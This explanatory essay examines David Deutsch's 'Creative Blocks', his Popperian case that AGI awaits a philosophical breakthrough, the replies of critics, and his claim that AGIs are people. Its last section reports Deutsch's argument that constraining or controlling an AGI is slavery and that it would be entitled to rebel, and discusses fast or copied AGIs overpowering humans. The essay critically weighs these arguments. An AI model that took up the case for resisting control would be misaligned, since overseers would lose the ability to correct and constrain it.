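# David Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": the claim that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough and that AGIs are people

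## The 2012 essay: why Deutsch thought computing power would not produce AGI

"Creative Blocks" is an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the British physicist David Deutsch. The online magazine Aeon published it on 3 October 2012. Deutsch used "AGI" for a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, unlike chess engines, search engines and most other software called artificial intelligence. He argued that such a program is possible but that sixty years of research had brought it no closer. In his view, faster computers would not help, because researchers lacked a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. He also held that an AGI would be a person, with a person's rights.

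Deutsch (born 1953) works at Oxford and founded the theory of quantum computation, the study of computers that exploit quantum physics. He had already set out the core of the essay in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The Guardian published an abridged version, and the Oxford Martin School (2012), a research institute at the university, reposted it. A blogger at Conscious Entities, who had read the abridged version first, complained in *Why no AGI?* (2015) that the cuts made Deutsch seem to miss points he had in fact understood.

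Every step of the argument after the first depends on the philosophy of Karl Popper. On a common view of science, people derive general theories from many observed instances, a procedure called induction. Popper denied that anyone could justify such an inference. *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism*, by the philosopher John Norton, explains that Popper replaced induction with a cycle of conjectures and refutations that needs only deductive logic. A scientist guesses a theory, deduces a prediction from it and compares the prediction with experience. A failed prediction means that something in the theory is wrong, while a successful one means only that the theory has survived a test.

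The guess itself does not come from the data. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) gives the example of Anaxagoras, who proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns, long before anyone could measure the distance to one. Deutsch calls the process conjecture and criticism, and he thinks all learning works this way, including how a child learns language.

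### Universality of computation

Deutsch begins by arguing from physics that AGI is possible. According to the principle of the universality of computation, a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can emulate whatever any physical object does, in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, including think. Anyone who denies this has to hold that the mind is not wholly physical, or that brains use some process no computer can imitate.

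Deutsch wrote in Aeon that the principle had been a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, which simplifies the history a little. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that an idealised machine, in Turing's case one that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, can compute every function that "would naturally be regarded as computable". Most mathematicians took this to be about the procedures a mathematician could follow. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, took "naturally" to mean "in Nature" and restated the conjecture as the physical claim that one universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist.

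That strong claim is false in classical physics because the possible states of a classical system form a continuum, while a Turing machine has only countably many possible finite inputs. The machine can therefore only approximate such a system. Deutsch described a quantum machine, with a finite processor and unlimited memory, that avoids this mismatch.

The 1985 paper shows that quantum theory is "compatible" with the principle, which sounds weaker than "proved". In it, Deutsch classed the principle with the conservation of energy, as an empirical claim that physics could one day overturn. In *The Mathematicians’ Misconception* (2018), he gives a different account of the wording. He says a referee insisted that Turing had meant mathematical intuition, not nature, so Deutsch renamed his result a proof of the "Turing Principle". The proof is from quantum theory, he says, and nobody should expect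 one from pure logic. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, was more cautious. He considered the principle still open for general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, and pointed out that quantum mechanics is a framework for theories, not a complete theory.

This gap probably does not matter much for the essay's argument, because nothing known about brains suggests that they depend on the parts of physics where the doubt lies. The argument does not require a quantum computer either. Deutsch notes that a quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine and differs only in speed. In the essay he rejected the idea that brains owe their special abilities to quantum computation, but did not have space to give his reasons.

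This is the best-supported step, but it shows only that a program for AGI exists, without showing how to find it. Strictly, it even allows for creating AGI without a theory of thinking, by copying a working brain in enough detail and running the copy. Because it assumes enough time and memory, it also cannot by itself rule out slow machines as the obstacle in 2012.

### Sixty years without progress

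Deutsch used the field's record to argue that a lack of computing power did not explain the failure to build an AGI. Turing expected in 1950 that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction. In 1968, Arthur C. Clarke expected such machines by 2001. Deutsch wrote that in 2012 nobody could program an AGI any better than Turing himself could have. He reasoned that if physics permits AGI and capable people have failed to build it for six decades, something they believe must be false, and he described the problem as "a severe log jam of misconceptions".

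One of Deutsch's smaller examples is the term "AGI" itself. After game-playing programs and chatbots came to be called "AI", researchers added the G to recover the old meaning, but the new label left the impression that an AGI is just a smarter kind of chatbot. Another example is the link many people make between general intelligence and self-awareness. Deutsch thought any competent developer could write a program that passes the mirror test, in which an animal or machine uses its reflection to learn facts about itself, and supposed that nobody had bothered because the ability is fairly useless. He also dismissed the philosopher John Searle's comparison of the computer model of the mind to older metaphors of steam engines and telegraphs, arguing that the computer is not a metaphor because universality follows from known physics.

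The weakest step in the argument is the inference that bad philosophy caused the failure. Sixty years of little progress would also be expected if AGI needed vastly more computation or many accumulated engineering advances. The claim that there had been "no progress whatever" also assumes that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing. If it comes in degrees or has parts, better chess programs and better translation might count as progress. Deutsch gives his reason for thinking existing software was not even a step toward AGI in the next part of his argument.

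### Why a list of right answers is not enough

Suppose a customer wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can specify it completely by listing the correct output for every temperature in the required range, such as 32 °F for 0 °C, 212 °F for 100 °C and −40 °F for −40 °C. A programmer may store the whole table or use the formula F = (9/5)C + 32. Either way, the program is correct if and only if its outputs match the list, so the customer can also use the specification to test it.

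The customer might instead want a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. If the programmers again work from a list of acceptable outputs, whoever wrote the list has already made the discovery, and a program that prints an item from it has explained nothing new. Without the list, the programmers need an algorithm that can come up with such explanations, and the customer did not know how to describe that algorithm. Readers quoted and disputed this passage, among others, in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

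Deutsch objects that a test like Turing's can show programmers that they have succeeded but not how to succeed. In Turing's test, a human judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Deutsch is answering the natural reply that nobody needs a list, because people can recognise a good answer when they see it.

Deutsch argued that a programmer would already need an AGI to evolve one automatically. An evolutionary algorithm would generate many variant programs, test them for thinking, keep the best and vary those again. Testing on that scale requires an automatic judge, and a judge that can tell thinking from its imitation must itself be able to think. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a later restatement of the case, Deutsch (2019) considered using human judges instead, through a vast online project. He saw no reason to expect that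 a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is any closer to being a person.

The point about the list is a sound argument. Deutsch asserts without argument that near-misses carry no usable information, and his case against evolutionary methods depends on that claim.

Biological evolution did produce thinking once, without a thinking being to judge the results. In Deutsch's account, early humans benefited from copying complicated behaviour such as fire-making, which they could not do without guessing what each part was for. The capacity for creative guessing therefore spread because it preserved culture. He infers this from the hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis that followed. If the capacity had spread because it led to innovation, there should have been much more innovation.

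The essay gives another argument against defining an AGI by its outputs, using the example of a brain in a vat that is alive but temporarily cut off from all its input and output channels. The brain goes on thinking, and may even be working out an explanation, while it does nothing that anybody could observe. So what makes it a thinker is not only a relation between inputs and outputs. The example shows that thought can occur without behaviour, but it leaves open how much an observer could learn from behaviour when there is some.

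In the 2019 essay, Deutsch made a similar point about goals, writing that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality". He wrote that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more tightly to lines of play likely to end in checkmate. A person playing chess can instead choose the most interesting continuation, or give up and invent a new game. People seeking understanding change their aims as they go, so a programmer has no fixed target to score them against.

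### Induction, prediction and reward

Deutsch thought it was a mistake, one Popper had exposed, to hope that a machine would pick up from experience an ability that programmers cannot specify. His example is the calendar. On thousands of consecutive days he had seen that the year began with "19", until one day it began with "20". He was not surprised, and he expected that "19" would not come back for some 17,000 years, until the year 19000, although no human being has ever lived through such an interval. From repetition alone, he would have expected another "19". He could work out which pattern would break, and when, because he had an explanation of how people number years. The rule that the future will be like the past is empty without a theory of the respects in which it will be alike.

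He was just as dismissive of the idea that minds are fundamentally devices for predicting their next sensory input. "Only a tiny component of thinking is about prediction at all", he wrote; people also think about right and wrong, infinity, fiction and thinking itself. He was right that human thought ranges widely, but he gave no support for the claim that prediction is only a tiny part of it. Nor does his argument rule out the possibility that a system trained to predict might acquire other abilities in the process.

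His third target was Bayesianism, here the doctrine that minds work by assigning probabilities to ideas and adjusting them in the light of evidence. The adjustment follows Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Under Bayes' rule, the new confidence in a hypothesis H equals the old confidence, P(H), multiplied by the probability of the evidence E if H is true and divided by the overall probability of E. The rule shifts confidence among hypotheses that somebody has already stated, but it cannot produce a new one. Deutsch gives the example of a person watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood. The onlooker has to think of a theory of what the groove is for before weighing it.

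Deutsch thought the doctrine was at its worst when applied to values. In a passage reproduced in another LessWrong post, *Creative blocks*, he objected that it allows only a behaviourist model, in which experience strengthens some values by reward and extinguishes others by punishment. He wrote that such input-output models suit most programming but are "hopeless for AGI". In the version reposted by the Oxford Martin School, he compared the approach to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours.

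The point about Bayes' rule is correct. But using it against every system that learns from data also requires the premise that no such system has any other way to produce hypotheses, which Deutsch took for granted.

### The missing theory

Deutsch argued that researchers instead needed a theory of how minds create explanations, precise enough to show whether a program has that ability without running it. He had applied the same standard in *The Beginning of Infinity*. The web page *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) takes its title from his rule of thumb in that book. It also quotes his forecast that once someone explains creativity, "programming it will not be difficult".

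Deutsch did hold that a good explanation is hard to vary. Elton retells his standard example. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. Anyone can swap in another god or mood and the myth explains the seasons just as well, and if the seasons had been different, a small change of plot would have covered that too. The modern explanation starts from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and nearly everything after that is geometry, so changing a part of it makes the predictions wrong. Being hard to vary is not the same as being simple, since "Demeter did it" is very simple but easy to vary.

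A programmer could not do much with the criterion, attractive as it is. Elton observed in 2020 that nobody had formalised it, so even the critical half of conjecture and criticism lacked an algorithm. The creative half was even less developed, because Popper had left the question of where conjectures come from to psychologists. Deutsch was asking for something that his own tradition did not contain, and he admitted that clearing away the misconceptions would not by itself supply it. He also gives little argument for his claim that the theory has to come before the program, and steam engines ran for over a century before thermodynamics explained them. He would presumably answer that a steam engine's output can be specified and a mind's cannot, but that answer relies on the dark-matter argument again.

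### One idea

Despite its bleak diagnosis, the essay ends hopefully. Deutsch argued that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer "cannot be all that difficult" and that it is plausible that a single idea stands between researchers and an AGI.

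Deutsch had some evidence for his premise about apes. He cited Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he read as showing that apes pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding its purpose. He argued the rest more hastily. A small genetic difference limits how much new information evolution had to add to an ape's brain, but programmers do not start with an ape's brain, and the comparison does not show how much that brain already contributed. The added information also need not amount to one idea, or to an idea that is easy to find. Deutsch claimed only that a single idea was plausible, and he added that it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

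## The first replies: engineering, search and statistics

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had helped to popularise the term "AGI", replied on 8 October 2012, five days after the essay came out, in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*. He argued that computers were still too weak, that funders had put little money into general intelligence, and that it was hard to combine many complex components into one working system. He did not think the field was waiting for one great idea.

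A defender of Deutsch could answer the point about hardware by saying that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, so researchers who knew what to write could have written it and waited. This assumes that researchers work out the program from a theory. If they find it by trial and error, slow machines do hold them back, because each trial takes too long. Goertzel's integration problem could also hide progress, since a system whose parts are useless until they all work together produces few visible results for most of its development. In 2012 nobody could tell whether Goertzel or Deutsch had the right explanation for the slow progress, because nobody had yet tried to build an AGI with ample computing power and money.

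Goertzel also compared the demand for a theory of minds to requiring a theory of beauty before anyone may paint. Like the history of the steam engine, this counts against any general rule that theory comes first. The comparison works less well for minds, because a painter without a theory of beauty can still judge what is beautiful and does so at every stroke, whereas a programmer has to build the ability to judge into the machine.

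He read the brain in a vat as the reverse of John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who follows a rulebook to give faultless answers in Chinese, so his behaviour is intelligent even though he doesn't understand the language. The brain in the vat understands but has no behaviour.

Goertzel's last question was why explanation and prediction should conflict. They need not, and on Popper's account a theory must yield predictions to be testable. Deutsch's complaint makes more sense as the claim that prediction is not enough. Babylonian astronomers, for example, forecast eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing what an eclipse was. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* suggested that Deutsch wanted learners to aim for laws such as the conservation of angular momentum, not just the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

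His claim that prediction is only a tiny part of thinking is harder to defend. In *David Deutsch On Artificial Intelligence* (thewarrior, 2013), a discussion of the essay on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter pointed out that people are aware of only the top layer of their thinking, so a great deal of prediction could go on underneath.

### Checking an answer without having it

The LessWrong users discussed the essay in more technical detail. harshhpareek started their thread with a link and some quotations. The thread dates from between 2013 and March 2016, since one commenter mentions the 2013 paper "Tiling Agents" and somebody linked to the thread from another page in March 2016.

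The most active critic of "Creative Blocks" did not see why explaining dark matter would be a problem for a program. The critic argued that a program can generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies, compare the results with existing measurements and propose experiments to decide among the remaining hypotheses, so nobody has to list the acceptable explanations beforehand.

An example from arithmetic shows why this is a good objection. The number 8,051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Anyone can write a test that multiplies two proposed factors and compares the result with 8,051, without knowing that the factors are 83 and 97. Deutsch's customer can likewise supply a test instead of a list or an algorithm, so the dilemma fails.

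The critic's proposed test, consistency with the experimental data, is too weak. A table of every measured galaxy speed would pass it without explaining any of the speeds, and so would the claim that an invisible spirit pushes each galaxy at exactly the observed speed. To reject such answers, a program would have to score how hard an explanation is to vary, and nobody had formalised that. Deutsch could still claim, more modestly, that nobody yet knew how to write a test for a good explanation.

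The critic accepted that the same method would not work for the Turing test, because a computer would have to try out millions of candidate programs on human judges. Another LessWrong commenter thought an imperfect automatic judge might be enough, and gave the halting problem as an example. Turing had proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, but someone could still try to evolve a program that guesses well. To score a guess of "runs forever", the computer can run the program in question for, say, a thousand steps. If it stops, the guess was wrong, and if it is still going, the guess is slightly more likely to be right. The scorer cannot solve the halting problem, but its scores can still be used to select better guessers. For intelligence, the commenter suggested starting with Go, poker, and simulations of hunting and social manoeuvring.

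This undermines Deutsch's claim that a judge of thinking programs must itself be able to think. It does not show that such selection would produce a program that thinks rather than one that just plays poker very well. The commenter claimed only that a thinking program was a conceivable outcome.

### Creativity as search

The critic also thought Deutsch had treated creativity as a mystery when researchers already knew how to program it: "Creativity is just search." On this view, a creative program looks through a space of possible ideas until it finds one that solves the problem.

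As stated, that claim is not very informative. A program that types at random, using 26 letters and a space, has about 10^286 possible texts to search through for a passage of 200 characters, or roughly two sentences. Vaniver, another user, called the claim "Correct, but not helpful" and compared it to saying that dark matter is just physics. Someone else remarked that one could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. In the discussion that thewarrior had opened, a commenter argued similarly that brute force can in principle solve nearly every well-defined problem in computer science, yet nobody regards those problems as solved.

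The critic objected that the search was supposed to learn from similar problems. Beginners at chess consider many moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters seem to rely more on memory. The critic also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore be good at only some kinds of problem, and the critic concluded that it has to learn from past ones. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because evolution or a programmer could instead have built in assumptions that suit the problems.

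Years before Deutsch's essay, Johnson considered in *Search and notions of creativity* how creativity could exist within computational search. He looked for it in the search process and in the capacity of the space being searched to facilitate creativity. Deutsch's problem comes up in both. A program that only adjusts the numbers in a fixed model cannot find an explanation that the model cannot express, and one LessWrong commenter thought the AI programs of the day had this limitation. A program that searches all possible explanations includes the right one in its search but still needs a way to find it.

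So the search view doesn't fill the gap Deutsch identified, though it makes the gap seem more ordinary. The critic expected better learning and search algorithms to fill it, which would take engineering rather than philosophy. That expectation was reasonable, but at the time nobody had an algorithm that supported it.

The writer at Conscious Entities had the opposite doubt, that the missing ability might not be computable. A mind has to recognise something before it can apply a rule to it. If recognition also followed rules, the mind would first have to recognise the things those rules apply to, and so on without end. A commenter answered that the regress can stop at something hardwired in the brain. That seems right, since a thermostat responds to heat without any rule for recognising it.

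### The calendar and Solomonoff induction

Deutsch's calendar example persuaded few of the statistically minded readers. One of them complained on LessWrong that Deutsch assumed all statistical methods were naive. The critic who had defended search pointed to a much less naive method, Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

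weight = 2^(−length in bits)

The method then throws out every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. To forecast the next item, it adds up the weights of the programs that remain:

P(next item is x) = weight of remaining programs that print x next / weight of all remaining programs

Suppose a learner has seen the years 1900 to 1999 in order. One program starts at 1900 and keeps adding 1. Another prints "19" followed by a two-digit counter that goes back to 00 after 99. Both reproduce all hundred years exactly, but the counting program gives 2000 next and the other gives 1900. If the counting program takes 40 bits and the other takes 50 (invented lengths), the counting program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If these are the only two programs considered, the learner gives 2000 a probability of about 99.9%, although every year it has seen began with "19".

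A learner that saw only the first two digits of each year would do much worse. The short program "print 19 forever" would fit all its data, so it would be wrong in 2000. Deutsch's example is a problem for a learner with that little data. But people see dates alongside an enormous amount of other information, including what they hear at school, and the LessWrong commenters saw no reason to deny a machine that information.

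Solomonoff induction also answers, in principle, the objection that Bayes' rule cannot produce a new hypothesis, because it starts with every hypothesis that a program can express. It even looks rather Popperian, since the programs act as conjectures that data can refute. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the quarrel between Popper's followers and the forum's Bayesians was a "paper tiger". There is still a real disagreement, though, because Solomonoff's method assigns probabilities to the surviving programs, whereas Popper thought that surviving a test did not make a theory more probable.

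No computer can carry out the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether one that has printed nothing so far ever will. The critic said that people had built time-limited versions that worked as expected, but agreed that these needed to be faster. Making them faster brings back the search problem. One commenter on Hacker News still thought David Hume's doubt about induction stood. Solomonoff's method does rest on a preference for short programs, which nobody has derived from data alone.

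A LessWrong commenter sympathetic to Deutsch made a better argument against statistics than Deutsch's calendar example. Every statistical method relies on assumptions and fails when they no longer hold, so its success depends on whether the underlying process stays stable. Reading the calendar every second instead of once a day gives 86,400 times as many observations but no more information about what happens in 2000. If governments had started a new calendar that year, the counting program would have failed too. Records of past calendar reforms might have helped, but only if the new reform resembled them. This is a real limit on learning from data, but it is less clear that people escape it. The commenter who had called Deutsch's picture of statistics naive observed that humans also have serious difficulty when the future is genuinely unlike the past.

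Deutsch's charge that Bayesianism is a kind of behaviourism is also too broad. A commenter on Hacker News accepted it for systems that choose actions to maximise a score. But Bayesian methods can also describe complicated internal models, and critics usually faulted behaviourists for ignoring such models.

### The chimpanzee argument

Deutsch's argument from chimpanzee DNA fared worst, because programmers do not start with an ape's brain. One commenter on LessWrong imagined that intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. Adding D to a chimpanzee would make a human, but D alone may be useless, and nobody had built a machine with A, B and C. Computers could already win at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but failed at things any dog can do. This objection defeats Deutsch's inference, and readers in 2012 already knew enough to make it.

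The day after the essay appeared, the blog post *Artificial Intelligence Needs a New Philosophical Foundation* (2012) also disputed the premise. It objected that geneticists did not yet understand the differences in genes and gene activity between two humans, let alone between humans and chimpanzees, so Deutsch had no basis for calling the difference tiny. The blogger considered this a side issue and agreed with him that AI needed new philosophy. The commonly cited figure of 98% shared DNA between the two species is wrong, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025). Even at 98%, a genome of about three billion letters would contain some 60 million differences. Most of them presumably have nothing to do with thinking, but such a large number is poor evidence that AGI needs only a single idea.

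harshhpareek wondered whether some of the information might lie outside the child's DNA altogether. A mother might shape the brain of the foetus by controlling which of its genes are active. That would not hurt Deutsch much, since human DNA also builds the mother. Culture is a more serious possibility. Another commenter recalled reading that chimpanzees had invented spears for hunting bush babies, but that such inventions spread by accident and do not seem to last. Perhaps humans have much the same kind of intelligence as other animals and are simply better at passing things on. Deutsch would reply that nobody can copy a complicated skill without creative guessing, as in his account of fire-making. If he is wrong about that, the decisive genetic change could have been as plain as a longer period of brain growth, which would take up very little DNA and give a programmer no idea how to write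 a mind.

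## AGIs as people: the case against control and the replies to it

"Creative Blocks" also makes a moral argument that AGIs are people. Deutsch defines an AGI as able to think in every way that people can, so anyone who denies that it is a person has to rely on something other than thinking, such as how much carbon it contains. In the version that the Oxford Martin School reposted, he calls denying personhood on such grounds racist. He thinks the ability to create new explanations makes something a person, whether it thinks with neurons or silicon chips.

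In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch called the claim that AGIs are people a guess. A year later, "Creative Blocks" presented it as a fact about the world and contrasted it with calling apes, foetuses or corporations "persons" to achieve some practical or philosophical aim. Deutsch allowed that there can be good reasons to protect such entities from harm, but he did not count them as people.

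Deutsch's criterion does not mention feelings. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, raised this in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker said that a machine might solve every problem while there was "no one home" to suffer. Deutsch answered that a computer can simulate everything a brain does, including its chemistry, so anyone who thinks feeling needs something more is a dualist. Pinker replied that feeling might depend on the material of the brain, which would not require a nonphysical substance. The universality of computation shows that a program can reproduce the brain's processing, but not whether that is enough for feeling. The answer affects the slavery charge, since much of what is wrong with slavery is the suffering it causes.

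### One person or many

Deutsch regards the running program, rather than the computer, as the person, so he thinks taking the computer away from an AGI would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery. But anyone can copy a program at the touch of a button, and he asks whether copies that are still running identically are one person or several. The answer affects how many votes they have and how serious a crime it is to delete one. A rogue programmer might also create billions of different AGIs, all with rights.

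Deutsch left open whether identical copies of an AGI are one person or several, and neither answer works well. Suppose three copies run in perfect step. If they are one person with one vote, deleting two of them harms nobody. But once each copy reads a different newspaper, they have different thoughts, so by ordinary standards they are three people, and whoever owns the computers has gained two votes. If they count as three people from the start, the owner can gain votes just by making copies. Democracies can give every adult a vote partly because nobody can create large numbers of adults this way.

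### Education and brainwashing

Deutsch thought the word "programming" was misleading for an AGI that is already running. He argued that a mind learns only by its own conjecture and criticism, so nobody can simply install ideas in it. Changing its beliefs means educating it or debating facts and morals with it, and treating it like any other program would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny".

Deutsch wrote that a program built so that it could not violate fixed constraints would lack creativity, and so would not be an AGI. Anyone who tries to control an AGI with constraints will therefore either make some thoughts impossible for it, in which case it isn't an AGI, or coerce a person, who will eventually rebel. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment", his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch added that such a person would be morally entitled to rebel. He compared building an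 AGI that cannot help playing chess to raising a child to lack the mental capacity to choose a path in life. He argued that giving AGIs full human rights and membership of human culture is both the ethical policy and the way to avoid a robot apocalypse.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), replying to a reader under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, objected that the slavery argument would also make a well-brought-up child a slave, since parents try to pass on their values too. He added that nobody chooses their goals from scratch. People get them from genes, upbringing and everything else that has happened to them, and Häggström was content to regard his as his own. He expected that AGIs would probably feel the same about theirs.

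One difference, however, is that a child can grow up to reject its parents' values. Deutsch does not object to giving an AGI values to start with, as long as it can revise them. In the conversation with Pinker, he even said that once AGI was near, it would be imperative to change laws, including those on education, so that AGIs do not become enemies of civilisation.

Some work on alignment now looks closer to this than to the science-fiction rules he was attacking, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. It generally favors cultivating judgment over imposing strict rules, and it says that by good values it does not mean a fixed set of correct ones. Deutsch could reasonably reply that Anthropic still trains the model and decides when the training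 has succeeded. His charge of brainwashing then depends on how free the model is to disagree, and calling the training "programming" cannot settle that.

### Whether creativity needs changeable values

Deutsch's best argument against constraints uses the example of nuclear power. He told Pinker that nobody in 1900 who listed the knowledge needed to generate plenty of electricity in 2000 would have included the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 to be unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Any other limit on its thoughts would also have blocked the solution to some problem eventually, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas a solution will require.

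Pinker accepted that a creative machine needs unlimited access to knowledge, but he asked why it should need to choose its own goals. Following David Hume, he held that a system's goals are independent of its knowledge, so a very intelligent machine might serve people happily forever. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals. The machine of 1900 would have had to choose between pursuing steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and it would have needed values it could change to do so.

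That reply is insufficient, because a machine choosing between steam and solar energy needs new subordinate goals but need not reconsider whether electricity is worth having, or whether it may kill people to get it. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 podcast with the writer Sam Harris, Deutsch gave the more general reason that morality has no fixed foundation. People improve their moral ideas by correcting errors, much as scientists improve theories, and can overturn even inborn drives. For example, some choose celibacy, and parachutists turn a fear of heights into fun.

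Those examples show that humans can revise very deep values, but not that every mind capable of explaining dark matter must be able to revise all of its values. A physicist who could never bring herself to torture anyone could still do physics, and could think about torture well enough to write a history of it. Deutsch is right that people are often mistaken, and that fixing a value forever is dangerous if the people who chose it were mistaken. This is a reason to distrust the designers, but it does not make a creative machine with a fixed value impossible.

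Limits on action are even easier to reconcile with creativity. The brain in a vat in Deutsch's essay can do nothing, yet it goes on thinking and may be creating an explanation. So people could confine an AGI, or check everything it tried to do, without making it less creative. Deutsch could still call this false imprisonment, but that would be a moral objection, and it could not rest on his claim that a controlled AGI is a contradiction in terms.

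### Universal explainers

Deutsch's view that AGIs would be no more dangerous than people comes largely from *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he argued that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and people can add to both with paper, computers and perhaps one day implants. He thought that if Rees meant a limit no such aid could remove, Rees was claiming that part of the world makes sense only to superhumans, which was no better than an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch concluded that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such".

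Being able to run any program is different from being able to understand every idea, as Searle's man with the Chinese rulebook illustrates. Deutsch knew that understanding also takes the right software, but his argument that human software has no limits is weak. An idea that no human could grasp might still describe an ordinary physical process rather than something supernatural.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* (2022), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what universality means for people who struggle with everyday tasks. He said that about 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey and cannot, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that if the problem affects 24% of the population, "it's definitely not hardware". Brain damage aside, he thinks such people lack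 knowledge or interest, which he counts as software. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He said that some of his relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel brought up identical twins raised in different adoptive families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might affect how parents treat a child, say between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that identical twins might share it. This is possible, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard because it is easy to vary, since any other trait or age would explain the correlation equally well.

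He also allowed that software can be genetic, meaning that a person is born with it but can change it. This makes his theory compatible with the twin studies, but "software" now covers any difference that somebody could in principle remove, even if nobody knows how. If an AGI had better software than any human, and humans could not learn it in time, it would have the same advantage as if it had a better brain.

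In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström had made a related objection to Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs would always be equal "in every important sense". He argued that even if humans can understand anything in principle, they have plenty of shortcomings now, and Deutsch's theory does not rule out robots capable of exterminating them. The two would then be unequal in one important sense, military power. In the blog discussion, he said Deutsch's reasoning would imply that he, as a universal explainer, could not possibly lose at chess to the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen.

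The chess joke refutes the phrase "in every important sense", though it is slightly unfair to Deutsch, who never said that universality makes humanity indestructible. Deutsch's own account of prehistory also refutes the phrase. In the 2019 chapter he says that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as people today, and he blames their long stasis on cultures that suppressed new ideas. A modern army would easily defeat prehistoric people, although both sides would be universal explainers.

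### Faster minds and more of them

Harris asked Deutsch about AIs that think no better than people but a million times faster. They would do nearly 20,000 years of thinking in a week, and might end up with very different goals. Deutsch answered that the AIs would have done one year of thinking before they had done 20,000. At that point humans could still adopt the AIs' ideas if they were better, or argue the AIs out of them if they were worse. He also expected humans to keep up, because the technology that speeds up AIs would provide add-ons for brains. He repeated this in 2019, when he called the worry about better hardware a fallacy.

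At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about half a minute, which leaves little time for argument. Deutsch's answer therefore depends on machines speeding up gradually enough for people to get their brain add-ons at each stage. Harris doubted this, since connecting a computer to a brain might be harder than building the AI. He had good reason, because a program can move to a faster chip as soon as one exists, while decades of faster chips haven't made neurons any faster. Deutsch thought Harris's scenario implausible. Even if it happened, he said, people would only be facing values as alien as those their own descendants would have had after 20,000 years without AI. That isn't much comfort if the AIs develop those values within a week and their plans for the planet conflict with people's own.

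Copying AGIs adds to the danger. In "Creative Blocks" Deutsch conceded that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do "enormous harm" if they turn to evil. He said this had nothing to do with AGIs, because good and evil ideas have always been in conflict and will be on any hardware. He made the same point to Pinker, saying that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and he thought people could do better with AGIs.

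If a billion AGIs grow up separately and turn out as well as children do, about ten will be dangerous, and the decent ones can help to stop them. If they are all copies of a single adult AGI, almost certainly none will be dangerous, but there is a 1 in 100 million chance that they all will be. The average number of dangerous AGIs is the same in both cases, but if the copies are dangerous, there will be no decent AGIs to resist them. Deutsch's figure also comes from human children, who share a long evolutionary history with the people raising them, so AGIs may turn out well less often.

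The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that software that can copy itself has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replied in 2019 that a copy needs hardware to run on, so an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy. Courts could fine it, and could treat an AGI that hides behind its copies like a gangster who sends underlings to commit crimes. These penalties might deter an AGI that lives under the law and has property to lose, but they would not stop a company or government that owns the hardware and wants more workers. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) point out that advanced AI systems take vastly more computing to develop than to run, so their makers would profit from running a great many of them.

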